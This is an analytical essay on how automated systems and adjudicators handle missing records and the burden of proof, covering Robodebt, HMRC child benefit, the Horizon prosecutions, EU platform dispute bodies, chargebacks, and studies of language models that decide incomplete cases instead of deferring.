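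The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the agency stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts that month, more than four years after the first pilot. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface that appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). One of the inquiry's 57 recommendations was to design policies mainly around the people they serve (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

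An Australian court approved a new Robodebt compensation settlement in June 2026, bringing the government's total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September, the government planned a law to make compensation for about 125,000 people tax-free, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

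### Frozen benefit cards at Bank of America

During the pandemic, California and other states paid unemployment benefits through prepaid debit cards issued by Bank of America. Fraud against the benefit programmes rose sharply, and thieves also took money from genuine recipients' cards. US law required the bank to investigate when a cardholder reported an unauthorised transfer. In July 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that from autumn 2020 to mid-2021 the bank had replaced reasonable investigations with an automated fraud filter.

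The filter was a simple set of flags. If a cardholder reported a theft and her account matched them, the bank could deny her claim and freeze the account, which immediately cut off her access to her benefits. Her report led the bank to suspect her when it should have started an investigation of the theft. The bank did not need to set her a deadline, because the account stayed frozen if she did nothing. The regulator found that the bank also made it difficult to unfreeze.

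The Bureau and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined the bank a total of $225 million and ordered it to compensate cardholders. The bank broke the law by failing to investigate, so the regulators did not have to establish what share of the denied claims were genuine. The statute put the burden of proof on the bank throughout this period, but in practice the filter shifted it to cardholders. A bank's AI adjudicator could do the same if it treated a fraud score as the result of an investigation.

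### British child benefit and the missing return journeys

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. In August 2025 it began a large-scale search for claimants who had moved abroad without telling it. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) is an official audit of what followed. The Home Office compared claimants with airline passenger data and reported those who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks.

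Airlines supplied these data before departure, so they included people who never travelled. One family had missed its flight because a child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The data also left out journeys by ferry, by train and across the Irish land border, so a family that flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin could appear never to have returned.

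HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then gave parents one month to prove that they lived in the UK. For trips to most European countries, parents received a 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC asked them for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from a school and a patient summary from a doctor. If a parent did not reply, HMRC ended the payments.

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff opened each enquiry and made each decision. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nevertheless recorded the case as an AI incident in *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025). The auditors described database matching followed by human decisions, which fits HMRC's description better than the OECD's.

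HMRC already had some of the evidence it was asking for. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant still worked in the UK, which cleared 13% of the cases they investigated. HMRC then contacted the remaining claimants and judged 61% of them ineligible, which it took as support for suspending payments immediately. For the larger rollout, it moved the payroll check to the end of the process because the temporary staff could not do it. It kept the immediate suspensions, although the 61% was that high partly because the check had already cleared some claimants.

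After complaints in October, HMRC restored a simpler version of the check, which cleared 5,327 of the 23,794 people whose payments it had suspended. By April 2026 it had confirmed or cleared 59% of the total and found 38% ineligible, with 3% unresolved. HMRC had begun letting parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have cleared some who were abroad. The 38% presumably includes parents who never replied. If so, it partly reflects the burden-of-proof default rather than actual ineligibility.

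Early figures were even less reliable. The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown* reported that HMRC first told Parliament it had confirmed the eligibility of 3,673 people, a figure that covered only cases up to 31 October. The eventual number was almost four times as high.

HMRC had reasonable grounds for asking parents for evidence, but none that required it to stop their payments before they had a chance to answer. A parent knows where she lives and can usually show it more easily than HMRC can prove that she has left. Questioning people with a suspicious travel record also bothers fewer families than asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility. HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout.

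In the second rollout, which began in March 2026, HMRC checks payroll records first and keeps paying while it waits for a reply. It suspends payments after a month without one and allows another month before it ends them. It also uses ferry and rail data and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people.

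### From an incomplete record to a penalty

All four cases followed a similar sequence. The institution treated an incomplete record as complete, gave people little time or help to correct it, and let a penalty or loss take effect if they failed. The institution or an employer often had easier access than the accused to the information that would have settled the matter.

| System | Record that triggered action | What it left out | Who could best supply that |
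|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Wages for a quarter | Which weeks the person worked | The employer |
| Robodebt | Income for a year | Earnings in each fortnight | The employer, or a recipient who had kept payslips |
| Benefit cards | Fraud flags | Who made the disputed transaction | The bank, by investigating |
| Child benefit | Airline passenger data | Cancelled trips and returns by land or sea | The parent, or in many cases HMRC's payroll records |

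In economic models, silence counts against a party who knows about the request and has the evidence. People accused by automated fraud systems often met neither condition. Suppose a system flags 100 people, 20 of whom have committed fraud. None of those 20 reply, and neither do half of the 80 innocent people, because they never see the letter or cannot find their documents. Of the 60 who stay silent, 40 are innocent. Silence has raised the probability of fraud from 20% to 33%, which is still far too low for a finding of fraud.

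An agency may still need a default decision to close a case when the person doesn't reply. It could stop or reclaim a payment by default without also concluding that the person lied. MiDAS treated a missed questionnaire as proof of both the debt and the intent to deceive, and a finding of intent could multiply the amount owed. An agency should have evidence of dishonesty before it penalizes someone for it, even if the person has not replied.

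The type of penalty may also affect how soon anyone notices a mistake. When HMRC cut off payments that families were still receiving, the families telephoned in large numbers, and HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. Michigan and Australia pursued many people who had stopped claiming years earlier and did not know they had anything to dispute, and those systems ran for much longer. Replacing the fixed rules with a language model would not necessarily help. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) cites MiDAS as a warning because the models tested in the paper also tended to decide cases on incomplete files.

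### When courts presume that the computer was right

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If the accused shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working, according to the Expert Witness Institute. The accused therefore bears a burden of production on reliability, although the prosecution must still prove guilt to the criminal standard.

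Putting the burden on the accused failed badly in the prosecutions of subpostmasters, who ran local branches for the Post Office. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, was conventional software supplied by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office treated it as a real loss. The subpostmaster had to deal with the shortfall at the end of the accounting period to carry on trading, and she could not register a dispute in Horizon. If she could not explain the shortfall, she might have to pay it herself or face prosecution.

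Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon (Mayer Brown, 2025). To rebut the presumption that Horizon worked properly, a subpostmaster needed evidence of faults, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the most useful records of them. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, argues that the prosecution and software developers should have to show that computer evidence is reliable, citing the subpostmasters' inability to rebut the presumption.

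The presumption was only part of the cause. The Post Office also failed to disclose evidence of problems with Horizon, and many defendants pleaded guilty. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), it found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by proceeding as if the accused had to prove that no money was missing. A different presumption might have led more courts to ask for the fault records, but it would not have guaranteed that the Post Office answered honestly.

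Parliament quashed the convictions as a group in May 2024 without deciding who had taken money, so there is no measured error rate like Michigan's.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption, and it stopped taking submissions that April. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records. The reform would therefore probably cover a bank's fraud score but not an ordinary login log. As of September 2026, the ministry still listed this as a "closed call for evidence" and appeared to have published no response. Keir Starmer's government, which launched the call, had ended by then, and the presumption apparently remained in force.

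### A presumption that the AI malfunctioned

Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose almost the opposite rule for American courts. A court would presume that an advanced AI system had malfunctioned if the system was opaque and made consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut the presumption. They argue that this puts the duty to explain a decision on those best able to explain it, and that courts already use presumptions to reflect probability, fairness and efficiency.

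Most computer records are accurate, which is a reason not to presume a malfunction. That reason applies to ordinary records, such as the time of an undisputed phone call, but less to records that a system selects because they look suspicious. For example, an agency might check a million benefit claims, of which 1% are overpaid. If its software flags all 10,000 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 9,900, it is right about 99% of all claims, but about half of the people it accuses are innocent.

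A stronger objection to requiring proof that a computer worked properly is that the proof can be impractical to provide. Before 2000, English courts admitted computer evidence only if the computer had been operating properly, or any fault had not affected the record's accuracy. There also had to be no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the record inaccurate. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing that rule because it was increasingly impractical to satisfy. A prosecutor could need expert evidence about a system that nobody had reason to doubt, and a defendant could exploit a missing certificate. Computer Weekly reported that the judge in the Horizon trial has also said there is no simple replacement for the present rules.

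The expense depends on when the duty arises and how many cases one examination can cover. Horizon ran in branches across the country, so an independent examination of its known faults could have informed hundreds of prosecutions, with further checks after major changes. Courts could also require proof only after a specific challenge, provided the accused could first see the fault records. Undisputed call times would then need no proof. Hiller and Sewell's proposal limits the cost by covering only opaque AI systems that make consequential decisions.

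That limit would exclude most of the systems described here. MiDAS and Robodebt were not advanced AI, and their worst rules were simple enough to explain in a sentence. The software averaged wages by design, not because of a malfunction. HMRC's passenger data could have recorded a family's outbound flight accurately and still have contained nothing about their ferry home. Proof that a system works does not show that its records cover the relevant events, so an adjudicator has to check the two separately.

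## What happens when missing records count against the record holder?

Since November 2024, social media users in the EU have been able to take disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based body that can rule against a platform that doesn't send it the disputed content. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, leave one up or suspend an account, without going to court. National regulators certify the independent bodies that hear these challenges, including Appeals Centre Europe.

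Software often makes the decisions that users dispute. Automated systems made 81% of Facebook's removals of unpaid posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Appeals Centre Europe promises that decisions on appeal are "made by people, not machines", but an AI adjudicator could apply the centre's burden-of-proof default.

### How a platform loses by default

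Under Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure*, the user identifies the post or account and explains the complaint in up to 3,500 characters. The centre checks that it covers the dispute, then asks the platform for a copy of the content, the policy it applied and the date it acted. If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour.

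Under the rules, this outcome applies only when the centre cannot tell whether the platform was right, so it is not an adverse inference. The user initially has to show only that the platform made a decision the centre can review, not that the decision was mistaken.

If the user wants someone else's post removed, the post is often still online, so reviewers can follow the link she gave them and decide the case without the platform's help.

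Users can file a dispute for free, and platforms pay a fee for each decision, including default decisions. According to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* (2026), these fees now fund the centre, which started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board. The centre is therefore paid for disputes in which it never sees the evidence, although it has repeatedly asked platforms to send more.

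### More than 10,000 decisions, mostly without the content

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) covers about 12,400 eligible disputes and 10,285 decisions. The centre made 7,378 of those decisions, or 72%, by default. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59%.

The results varied greatly by type of dispute. The centre did not publish a total for decisions on suspended accounts, so the figure in the table is the overall total minus the totals for the other two types.

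| What the user challenged | Decisions | Decisions after reviewing content | Centre disagreed with platform on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | Roughly 5,200 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of a post | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove a post | More than 3,200 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Users won 88% of all cases if default decisions count as wins. That figure does not measure how often platforms were wrong, because in most of those cases nobody checked the platform's decision. Similarly, *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in 2025 User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in only 72.1% of those in which it carried out a substantive legal review.

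The difference matters most for suspensions. When reviewers saw the content that had led to a suspension, they agreed with the platform almost two-thirds of the time. If the cases decided by default were similar, most of them favored users whose suspensions followed the platform's rules. But those cases may have been different, because a platform could have sent content mainly when it expected to win.

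Platforms failed to supply the content in more than 97% of the suspension disputes that the centre decided. A platform's silence could in theory be a sign that the content would have hurt its case, but when a record holder is silent in nearly every dispute, its silence in one is almost no evidence about that user's account.

The centre reviewed a much larger share of disputes about posts that platforms had left up, probably in part because it could view those posts through their links. In its first ten months it reviewed 16 YouTube posts this way, although YouTube had sent it nothing. The higher share is therefore weak evidence that the threat of losing made platforms cooperate.

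### Did the rule make platforms send more?

Appeals Centre Europe began issuing default decisions in large numbers in August 2025. Its monthly total rose from 110 decisions in July to 818 in August, according to its *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* (2025). The centre reported that the share of cases in which it received content had "plateaued", which suggests that the prospect of losing was not a strong incentive for platforms to send more over the following months.

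The two reports do not show that the rule reduced disclosure, but they give little sign that it increased it. The centre had reviewed the content in 48% of its decisions up to August 2025, but in only 28% of those between April 2025 and March 2026. Much of that fall has causes other than the rule. The centre started accepting suspension disputes in June 2025, and these rarely came with content. Before August, cases without content had mostly waited for a decision, so they were missing from the earlier figures. The two periods also overlap by five months, and there is no comparison group of platforms that faced no default.

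One likely reason is that losing has little consequence for the platform. Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Tech Policy Press (2025) that the rulings are in effect advisory. Platforms must engage with dispute bodies in good faith, and a regulator could act against one that does not. But a platform that loses by default can leave the account suspended. A bank that lost the $900 dispute under a binding rule would have to pay the customer.

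Nobody has published how often platforms carry out default decisions in particular. The available figures combine them with decisions on reviewed content:

- By the end of August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe had ruled against platforms about 1,200 times. It knew of roughly 110 cases in which Meta or TikTok had carried out the ruling, or about 9%. Each company had accepted around half of the rulings to which it responded.
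- Meta received 491 decisions about Facebook from all dispute bodies in the first half of 2025, of which 295 went against it. It reported carrying out the decision in 32% of disputes, without explaining how it counted decisions in its favour. Almost all of this came before the surge in default decisions.
- At User Rights, the final outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. These figures include cases in which the body agreed with the platform or the platform changed its mind early.

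The gap between TikTok and Meta suggests that compliance depends heavily on how willing the platform is. User Rights decided 66% of its disputes over restricted content without the information it needed, and nearly all of those decisions favoured the user. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and have an interest in its success, but these figures don't make the system look good.

Reviewing the content does not guarantee that a platform will comply either. Three civil society groups brought Appeals Centre Europe more than 1,000 disputes about posts that its staff could read. The centre disagreed with the platform in 68% of them, but knew of only a "handful" of cases in which the platform had acted on its decision. A default decision gives a platform even less reason to act, because it contains no argument that the platform's original decision was wrong.

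### Why the content did not arrive

Some platforms withheld content for reasons unrelated to what it showed. YouTube sent the centre no content in its first ten months. A spokesperson told Courthouse News that the centre had not "put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for YouTube to share user data (*EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*, 2025). The company wanted a data-sharing agreement that complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

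The ODS Network, an association of certified dispute bodies, takes the opposite view in *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026). It argues that platforms cannot insist on a separate agreement before sharing the data, because the Digital Services Act and the GDPR already allow them to share it. YouTube and Appeals Centre Europe later signed such an agreement, and YouTube then sent its first content. The default decisions may have encouraged YouTube to negotiate, but so may the criticism in the centre's first report. The agreement removed an obstacle that the default decisions alone had not.

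Platforms also refuse because they say they acted against a user's behaviour, which they argue Article 21 does not cover. The ODS Network accepts this for some conduct, such as logging in from a blocked device. It objects when a platform describes repeated rule-breaking posts as behaviour, since each post is content that a reviewer could read. It reproduces several refusals that name neither the post nor the evidence. The network's members collect fees from the disputes they accept, so they have a reason to prefer a broad reading of the law. But they cannot check whether the platform is right when its refusal does not identify a post.

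Other obstacles are administrative. Platforms sometimes cannot find the content, even when the user has supplied everything the platform asked for. Austria's dispute body found that a complicated registration process hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. The ODS Network also describes mismatched deadlines, where a dispute body asks for information within seven days but the platform normally takes 28. The body starts writing its decision after two weeks, and the platform's reply arrives a week later. Deciding against the platform by default in such a case would penalise it for the dispute body's timetable.

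A default cannot recover a post that the platform has already deleted, but better record systems can help dispute bodies get the records they need. Meta lets users generate a reference number, which often allows Meta to find the disputed post automatically and send it to the dispute body. TikTok had no such number in the first reporting period, and its disputes took the centre an average of 118 days, compared with 57 for Facebook. The ODS Network wants platforms to keep the records behind a permanent suspension for at least 360 days, because some platforms say they must delete account data after six months.

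Asking the platform to look again can also settle a dispute. User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start and invites it to reconsider. Eder and colleagues report that platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, although the rate ranged from more than half at one platform to about 2% at another. An AI adjudicator could do the same before asking for any records.

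### Card payments and the merchant's burden

A default that favours users could attract false claims, but the ODS Network sees no worrying pattern of abuse so far. Eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe increased ninefold between April 2025 and March 2026, but the centre was adding platforms and dispute types at the time. It once charged users a refundable €5 fee to prevent abuse but has since dropped it. A dishonest user has little to gain from a ruling that the platform can ignore. Chargebacks are a better test of abuse because the claimant receives money.

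A *chargeback* is a card payment that the buyer's bank reverses after a complaint. If a buyer tells her bank that a $60 pair of shoes never arrived, the bank can take the money back from the merchant through the card network. The merchant can contest this by sending evidence, usually a delivery record, before the network's deadline. If the merchant sends nothing, the buyer keeps the refund. Bank staff and conventional software have handled most of these disputes, so the history of chargebacks does not directly show how an AI adjudicator would perform.

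Unlike a social media platform that loses at a dispute body, the merchant loses the $60, so it has a reason to pay for tracked delivery and keep the records. The rules also set out in advance what counts as proof. Since April 2023, Visa has let an online merchant answer some claims of card fraud with records of two earlier payments on the same card. Those payments must be between 120 and 365 days old, and the cardholder must not have reported them as fraud. At least two details, such as the delivery address and the device, must match the disputed payment, and one of them must be the device or the IP address.

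A merchant that meets this test moves the loss back to the cardholder's bank. The test is clear enough for software to apply, but a new customer has no earlier payments to match, and a match cannot distinguish the cardholder from a teenager using the same tablet. A delivery record may likewise show that the goods reached the building but not that the buyer received them.

A dishonest buyer can use the same process to keep both the shoes and the money, which the payments industry calls "friendly fraud". Many estimates of how often this happens deserve little weight because they come from companies that sell protection against it. An uncontested chargeback is also weak evidence of whether the buyer lied, since the claim may not have been worth the seller's effort to contest.

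### Refunds without returns in China

Under "refund-only" policies, Chinese marketplaces let some buyers get their money back without returning the goods. Pinduoduo adopted the practice around 2021, and rivals including Taobao, JD.com and Douyin had followed by early 2024. The marketplaces could approve refunds over sellers' objections, and the sellers bore the loss.

Sellers complained that buyers were claiming refunds for goods that had nothing wrong with them, and some sellers went to court over very small sums. In August 2024, Taobao began leaving more of these decisions to highly rated sellers. In April 2025, Chinese media reported that the main marketplaces were ending the practice and that, once a buyer had received the goods, the seller would decide whether to give a refund without a return.

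The withdrawal does not show that most claims were false. Sellers would also have disliked paying honest claims without getting the goods back, and Chinese officials were trying to curb the marketplaces' price competition more generally. The policy was flawed by design however many buyers lied, because the company that chose the rule did not pay when it produced a wrong decision.

Suppose a marketplace that sells $15 items receives 200 genuine complaints and 50 false ones, and a $5 review would reliably tell them apart. Reviewing all 250 would cost $1,250, while paying the false claims would cost $750, so automatic refunds are cheaper. If word of the automatic refunds spreads and false claims rise to 300, reviewing becomes cheaper, because paying the false claims would cost $4,500 and reviewing all 500 complaints would cost $2,500.

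A marketplace that paid the refunds itself would have a reason to start reviewing claims once more than a third were false. If sellers paid, the marketplace would save money by not reviewing claims, however many were false. It might still act to keep sellers from leaving, but only after they had absorbed the losses.

### Photographs of damage that never happened

If a buyer has to return a broken cup, the seller can examine it. But postage can cost more than the cup, and some goods spoil on the way back, so sellers and marketplaces often accept photographs instead. Image generators have made such photographs much easier to fake. In late 2025, a Chinese seller of live crabs received pictures and videos in which most of an order appeared to have arrived dead. According to WIRED, she noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs changed between videos and that one crab had an extra leg.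 The police detained the buyer for eight days.

The Guardian reported in August 2025 that an Airbnb host in New York had sought more than £12,000 from a guest for damage to a flat. The guest noticed differences between two photographs of the same cracked table and argued that somebody had manipulated them. Airbnb first told her to pay about £5,300, but accepted her appeal after the newspaper asked about the case.

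These two cases cannot show how common fabricated photographs are. The seller and the guest caught these ones partly because the images contained visible mistakes, and better image generators will make fewer mistakes. An adjudicator that accepted any realistic photograph as proof would then become easier to cheat, even if its rules stayed the same.

In both disputes the claimant was the record holder for damage. Requiring a seller to disprove damage would put the burden on someone who could not inspect the goods, though it could still be reasonable to require the seller to prove that a parcel arrived.

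### When the reversed default works

A record holder has good reason to produce a favourable record if losing would cost more than sending it. It must also be able to find the record and share it lawfully before the deadline. A bank that could retrieve its logs for $5 would normally meet these conditions in the $900 dispute if the ruling were binding.

The rule produces automatic wins without more disclosure when the record holder can ignore the ruling or cannot supply the record. Making rulings binding would give a platform a reason to search for a post it had not bothered to find, but it would not recover a deleted post or settle a disagreement about privacy law. It would also make mistakes more serious. If platforms had been obliged to carry out every default decision on suspensions, they might have restored thousands of accounts they had rightly closed. To tell whether its default is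 working, an adjudicator should track how many of the records it requests arrive, because the share of claimants who win can rise while disclosure stays the same.

False claims become attractive when payment is quick, a claim is easy to make, and the other side has no record that could disprove it. Binding rulings increase both the pressure to disclose records and the reward for lying. Asking for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a returned item, can limit false claims, and so can checking repeat claimants more closely. Those closer checks also catch some honest people. If a thief steals parcels from a buyer's building, the buyer may truthfully report five missing deliveries in a year while the courier's records show that all five arrived.

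## What do language models do when evidence is missing?

Language models often decide a case on an incomplete file when they should ask for the missing facts. In the test closest to real adjudication, four AI systems failed to defer in about 85% of unemployment claims that lacked a deciding fact, and one of them denied benefits in most of those claims. Telling a model to defer helps, but it can also stop the model from deciding cases when it has enough evidence. Researchers have studied this in experiments, not live disputes, and most of the experiments had no opposing parties.

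### Unemployment claims with facts removed

Afane and colleagues at Stanford worked with Colorado's labor department, which let them study the guidance it uses to train human adjudicators. They wrote 250 questions about the state's unemployment law. In 139 of them (56%), they withheld one to four facts that the decision depended on, so the right answer was "inconclusive". The other questions included all the facts needed for a decision.

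In one case in the paper, a worker quits within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, in an area where the job usually pays $32 to $38. She looks eligible, but Colorado also requires that the cut was unreasonable and that she objected to it. The description omits whether she objected and whether the employer cut everyone's pay.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about documents. Each system received the same statutes and agency guidance. They answered 84% to 90% of the complete cases correctly, but deferred in only 15% of the incomplete ones on average. A nearly empty file was easier to recognise as incomplete than a file with one gap. GPT 5.2 deferred in 70% of cases with four missing facts, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM deferred in only 7% of cases with one. A complaint file that lacks only the bank's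 login log would be one of the harder cases.

Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, or 68%, although none contained a disqualifying fact. These denials in effect put the burden of proof on the claimant, which is the wrong party when the law requires the employer to prove misconduct. The four systems also differed in how often they wrongly denied or wrongly approved claims, so an agency could change who loses on an incomplete file by switching to another company's model.

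The wording of the test probably made the results worse. The basic prompt asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and did not mention that a case might be inconclusive, so the results partly show how models follow that request. But an agency in a hurry could easily write a similar prompt and would then get similar behaviour.

Missing facts are a particular risk for people without lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that they may leave out a fact because they don't know it matters. It cites an experiment in which, 41.1% of the time, models silently assumed a value for an omitted fact and answered.

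### When "not enough evidence" is an allowed answer

Models defer more often when they have an explicit way to do so, at least when the gap is obvious. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withheld the relevant evidence for 300 factual claims and supplied only material about other claims. The smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, still reached a verdict on 43 claims (14%), and the larger one, with 27 billion, did so on 21 (7%). Both rates are far below those in Colorado, but it is easier to notice that a whole file is about the wrong subject than that one fact is missing.

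Of the smaller model's 43 verdicts, 27 matched the answer the test's creators considered correct. Some of those answers may have been in the model's training data, but that data could not show whether a particular bank customer made a transfer.

Giving models an explicit "conflicting" label does not always stop them from picking a side when the evidence conflicts. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested models that could label a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting, or lacking enough evidence. The prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples. Four recent models still picked a side on 21% to 48% of the claims that the main dataset labelled as conflicting, and they did so at comparable rates when the evidence was insufficient.

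One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models called the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96%. Xu did not complete an independent check of the dataset's labels, so some apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings of the evidence.

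When Xu asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side. If a bank's logs show the customer's usual phone but an unusual location, a model that picks the likelier-sounding story decides the dispute without determining who has the burden of persuasion.

### Instructions to defer

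Afane and colleagues then gave three of the systems a more detailed prompt. They instructed the systems to check each legal requirement, deadline and threshold, to assume nothing unstated, and to answer "inconclusive" and name the missing facts when critical information was missing. The table shows the percentage of cases each system handled correctly. For an incomplete case, the correct response is to defer.

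| System | Complete, basic prompt | Incomplete, basic prompt | Complete, detailed prompt | Incomplete, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |

With the new prompt, GPT 5.2 improved most on incomplete cases but became worse at deciding complete ones. Per 100 cases of each kind, it made 60 more correct deferrals and 17 fewer correct decisions. Unnecessary deferrals also do harm, usually to the person waiting for the money. Sonnet 4.5 avoided this trade-off, but it still decided more than half of the incomplete cases.

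More elaborate reasoning did not remove the trade-off. The team tried five established techniques on GPT 5.2, including step-by-step reasoning and a debate between several copies of the model. With these techniques and the detailed instructions, the model deferred in only 49% to 64% of incomplete cases. When the team also told it to look for gaps in the information, it deferred in 84% to 96%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell to between 50% and 74%.

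The detailed prompt also told the models to assume that a claimant was able and available to work unless the case stated otherwise. The team added this because adjudicators check availability in every claim and the study was not focused on it. But the instruction works as a presumption in the claimant's favour, which shows how easily someone writing a prompt can assign a burden of proof, perhaps without realising it. The study did not measure how reliably the models followed this instruction.

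### A checklist before the decision

The team's own method, called SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), separates finding gaps from deciding the case. It first retrieves the relevant law and guidance, and then uses a language model in three roles:

1. One agent lists what the law requires, without assessing the case.
2. Another compares each requirement with the facts. It quotes the passage that satisfies the requirement or marks the requirement as unaddressed, and then judges whether each gap could affect the result.
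3. A supervising agent reviews both pieces of work and can overrule them.

If a critical gap remains, SPEC answers "inconclusive" and names the missing information; otherwise, it decides the case. Running on Sonnet 4.5, it handled 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones correctly. With the basic prompt, the same model deferred in only 8% of incomplete cases.

The separate supervisor contributed most. Merging that role with fact-checking reduced correct deferrals from 89% to 70%. A single agent doing all three jobs reached 75%. SPEC also performed differently on other models. GPT 5.2 deferred readily and was less likely to decide complete cases, while Gemini 3 was more likely to decide.

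Afane and colleagues cite research in which human adjudicators looked for more facts in 87% of unemployment claims, and they expect SPEC's advantage to be larger in real use. That is plausible for its advantage over most of the alternatives, but not over GPT 5.2 with the detailed prompt. In the study's own mix of cases, GPT 5.2 handled 80% correctly and SPEC handled 89%. If 87% of claims were incomplete, and each system's accuracy on complete and incomplete claims stayed the same, GPT 5.2 would handle about 87% correctly and SPEC 89%.

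Real files may also be harder than the incomplete cases in the study, which the team made by removing facts from complete ones. In real disputes, parties give vague answers, contradict each other and disagree about which facts matter.

SPEC accepts any stated fact that nothing else in the file contradicts. This suits a test built from short descriptions, but in a dispute it could favour the party that holds the records. If a bank wrote that its logs showed a correct passcode, and its customer had no way to contradict this, SPEC would treat the statement as established even if the bank had attached no logs. If the two sides directly contradicted each other on a decisive fact, SPEC would mark a gap.

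### When a missing entry proves something

Sometimes the record holder sends a record that lacks a relevant entry. An AI adjudicator then has to work out whether the record would have included the event if it had happened, because the missing entry proves something only if it would have.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called CROWN-QA. Its main part contains 2,500 pairs of examples. The examples in each pair have the same question and the same list of facts, which never includes the item asked about. They differ only in how they describe the list's coverage.

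For example, one question is whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The model receives three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The correct answer is no if the titles come from the conference's "master index", but unknown if they come from its "highlights digest", because a digest leaves some papers out.

A model can err by answering "no" when the list is not complete enough to justify it, or "unknown" when the list is complete. Each cell of the table gives the rate of wrong "no" answers, followed by the rate of wrong "unknown" answers.

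| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation of the rule | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule explained | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule explained, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule explained, answer "unknown" if unsure | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |

Without an explanation of the rule, all three models were more likely to treat a partial list as complete than to doubt a complete one. As in Colorado, telling a model to be cautious often replaced one error with the other. With the extra instruction to prefer "unknown", Qwen gave half as many wrong "no" answers but more than twice as many wrong "unknown" answers.

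Results were much worse than the averages suggest when only the source's name indicated that a list was partial. With the rule explained, Haiku answered both members of 98% of the pairs correctly when the text stated whether a list was complete or partial, but only 11% when it had to infer this from names such as "system of record" and "activity feed". Gemma treated all the partial sources identified only by name as complete.

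Some of those names are ambiguous, since an activity feed could show all activity. The name "highlights digest" much more clearly implies that something has been left out, yet in the four main test conditions no model recognised such a digest as partial more than 32% of the time.

The models also made errors when the text prominently mentioned a complete source but the list they saw was not that source. With the rule explained, Haiku got both members right in only 57% of these pairs, and the other two models did so in about 40%. A bank could cause the same confusion by mentioning its full security log in a cover letter but attaching only an extract.

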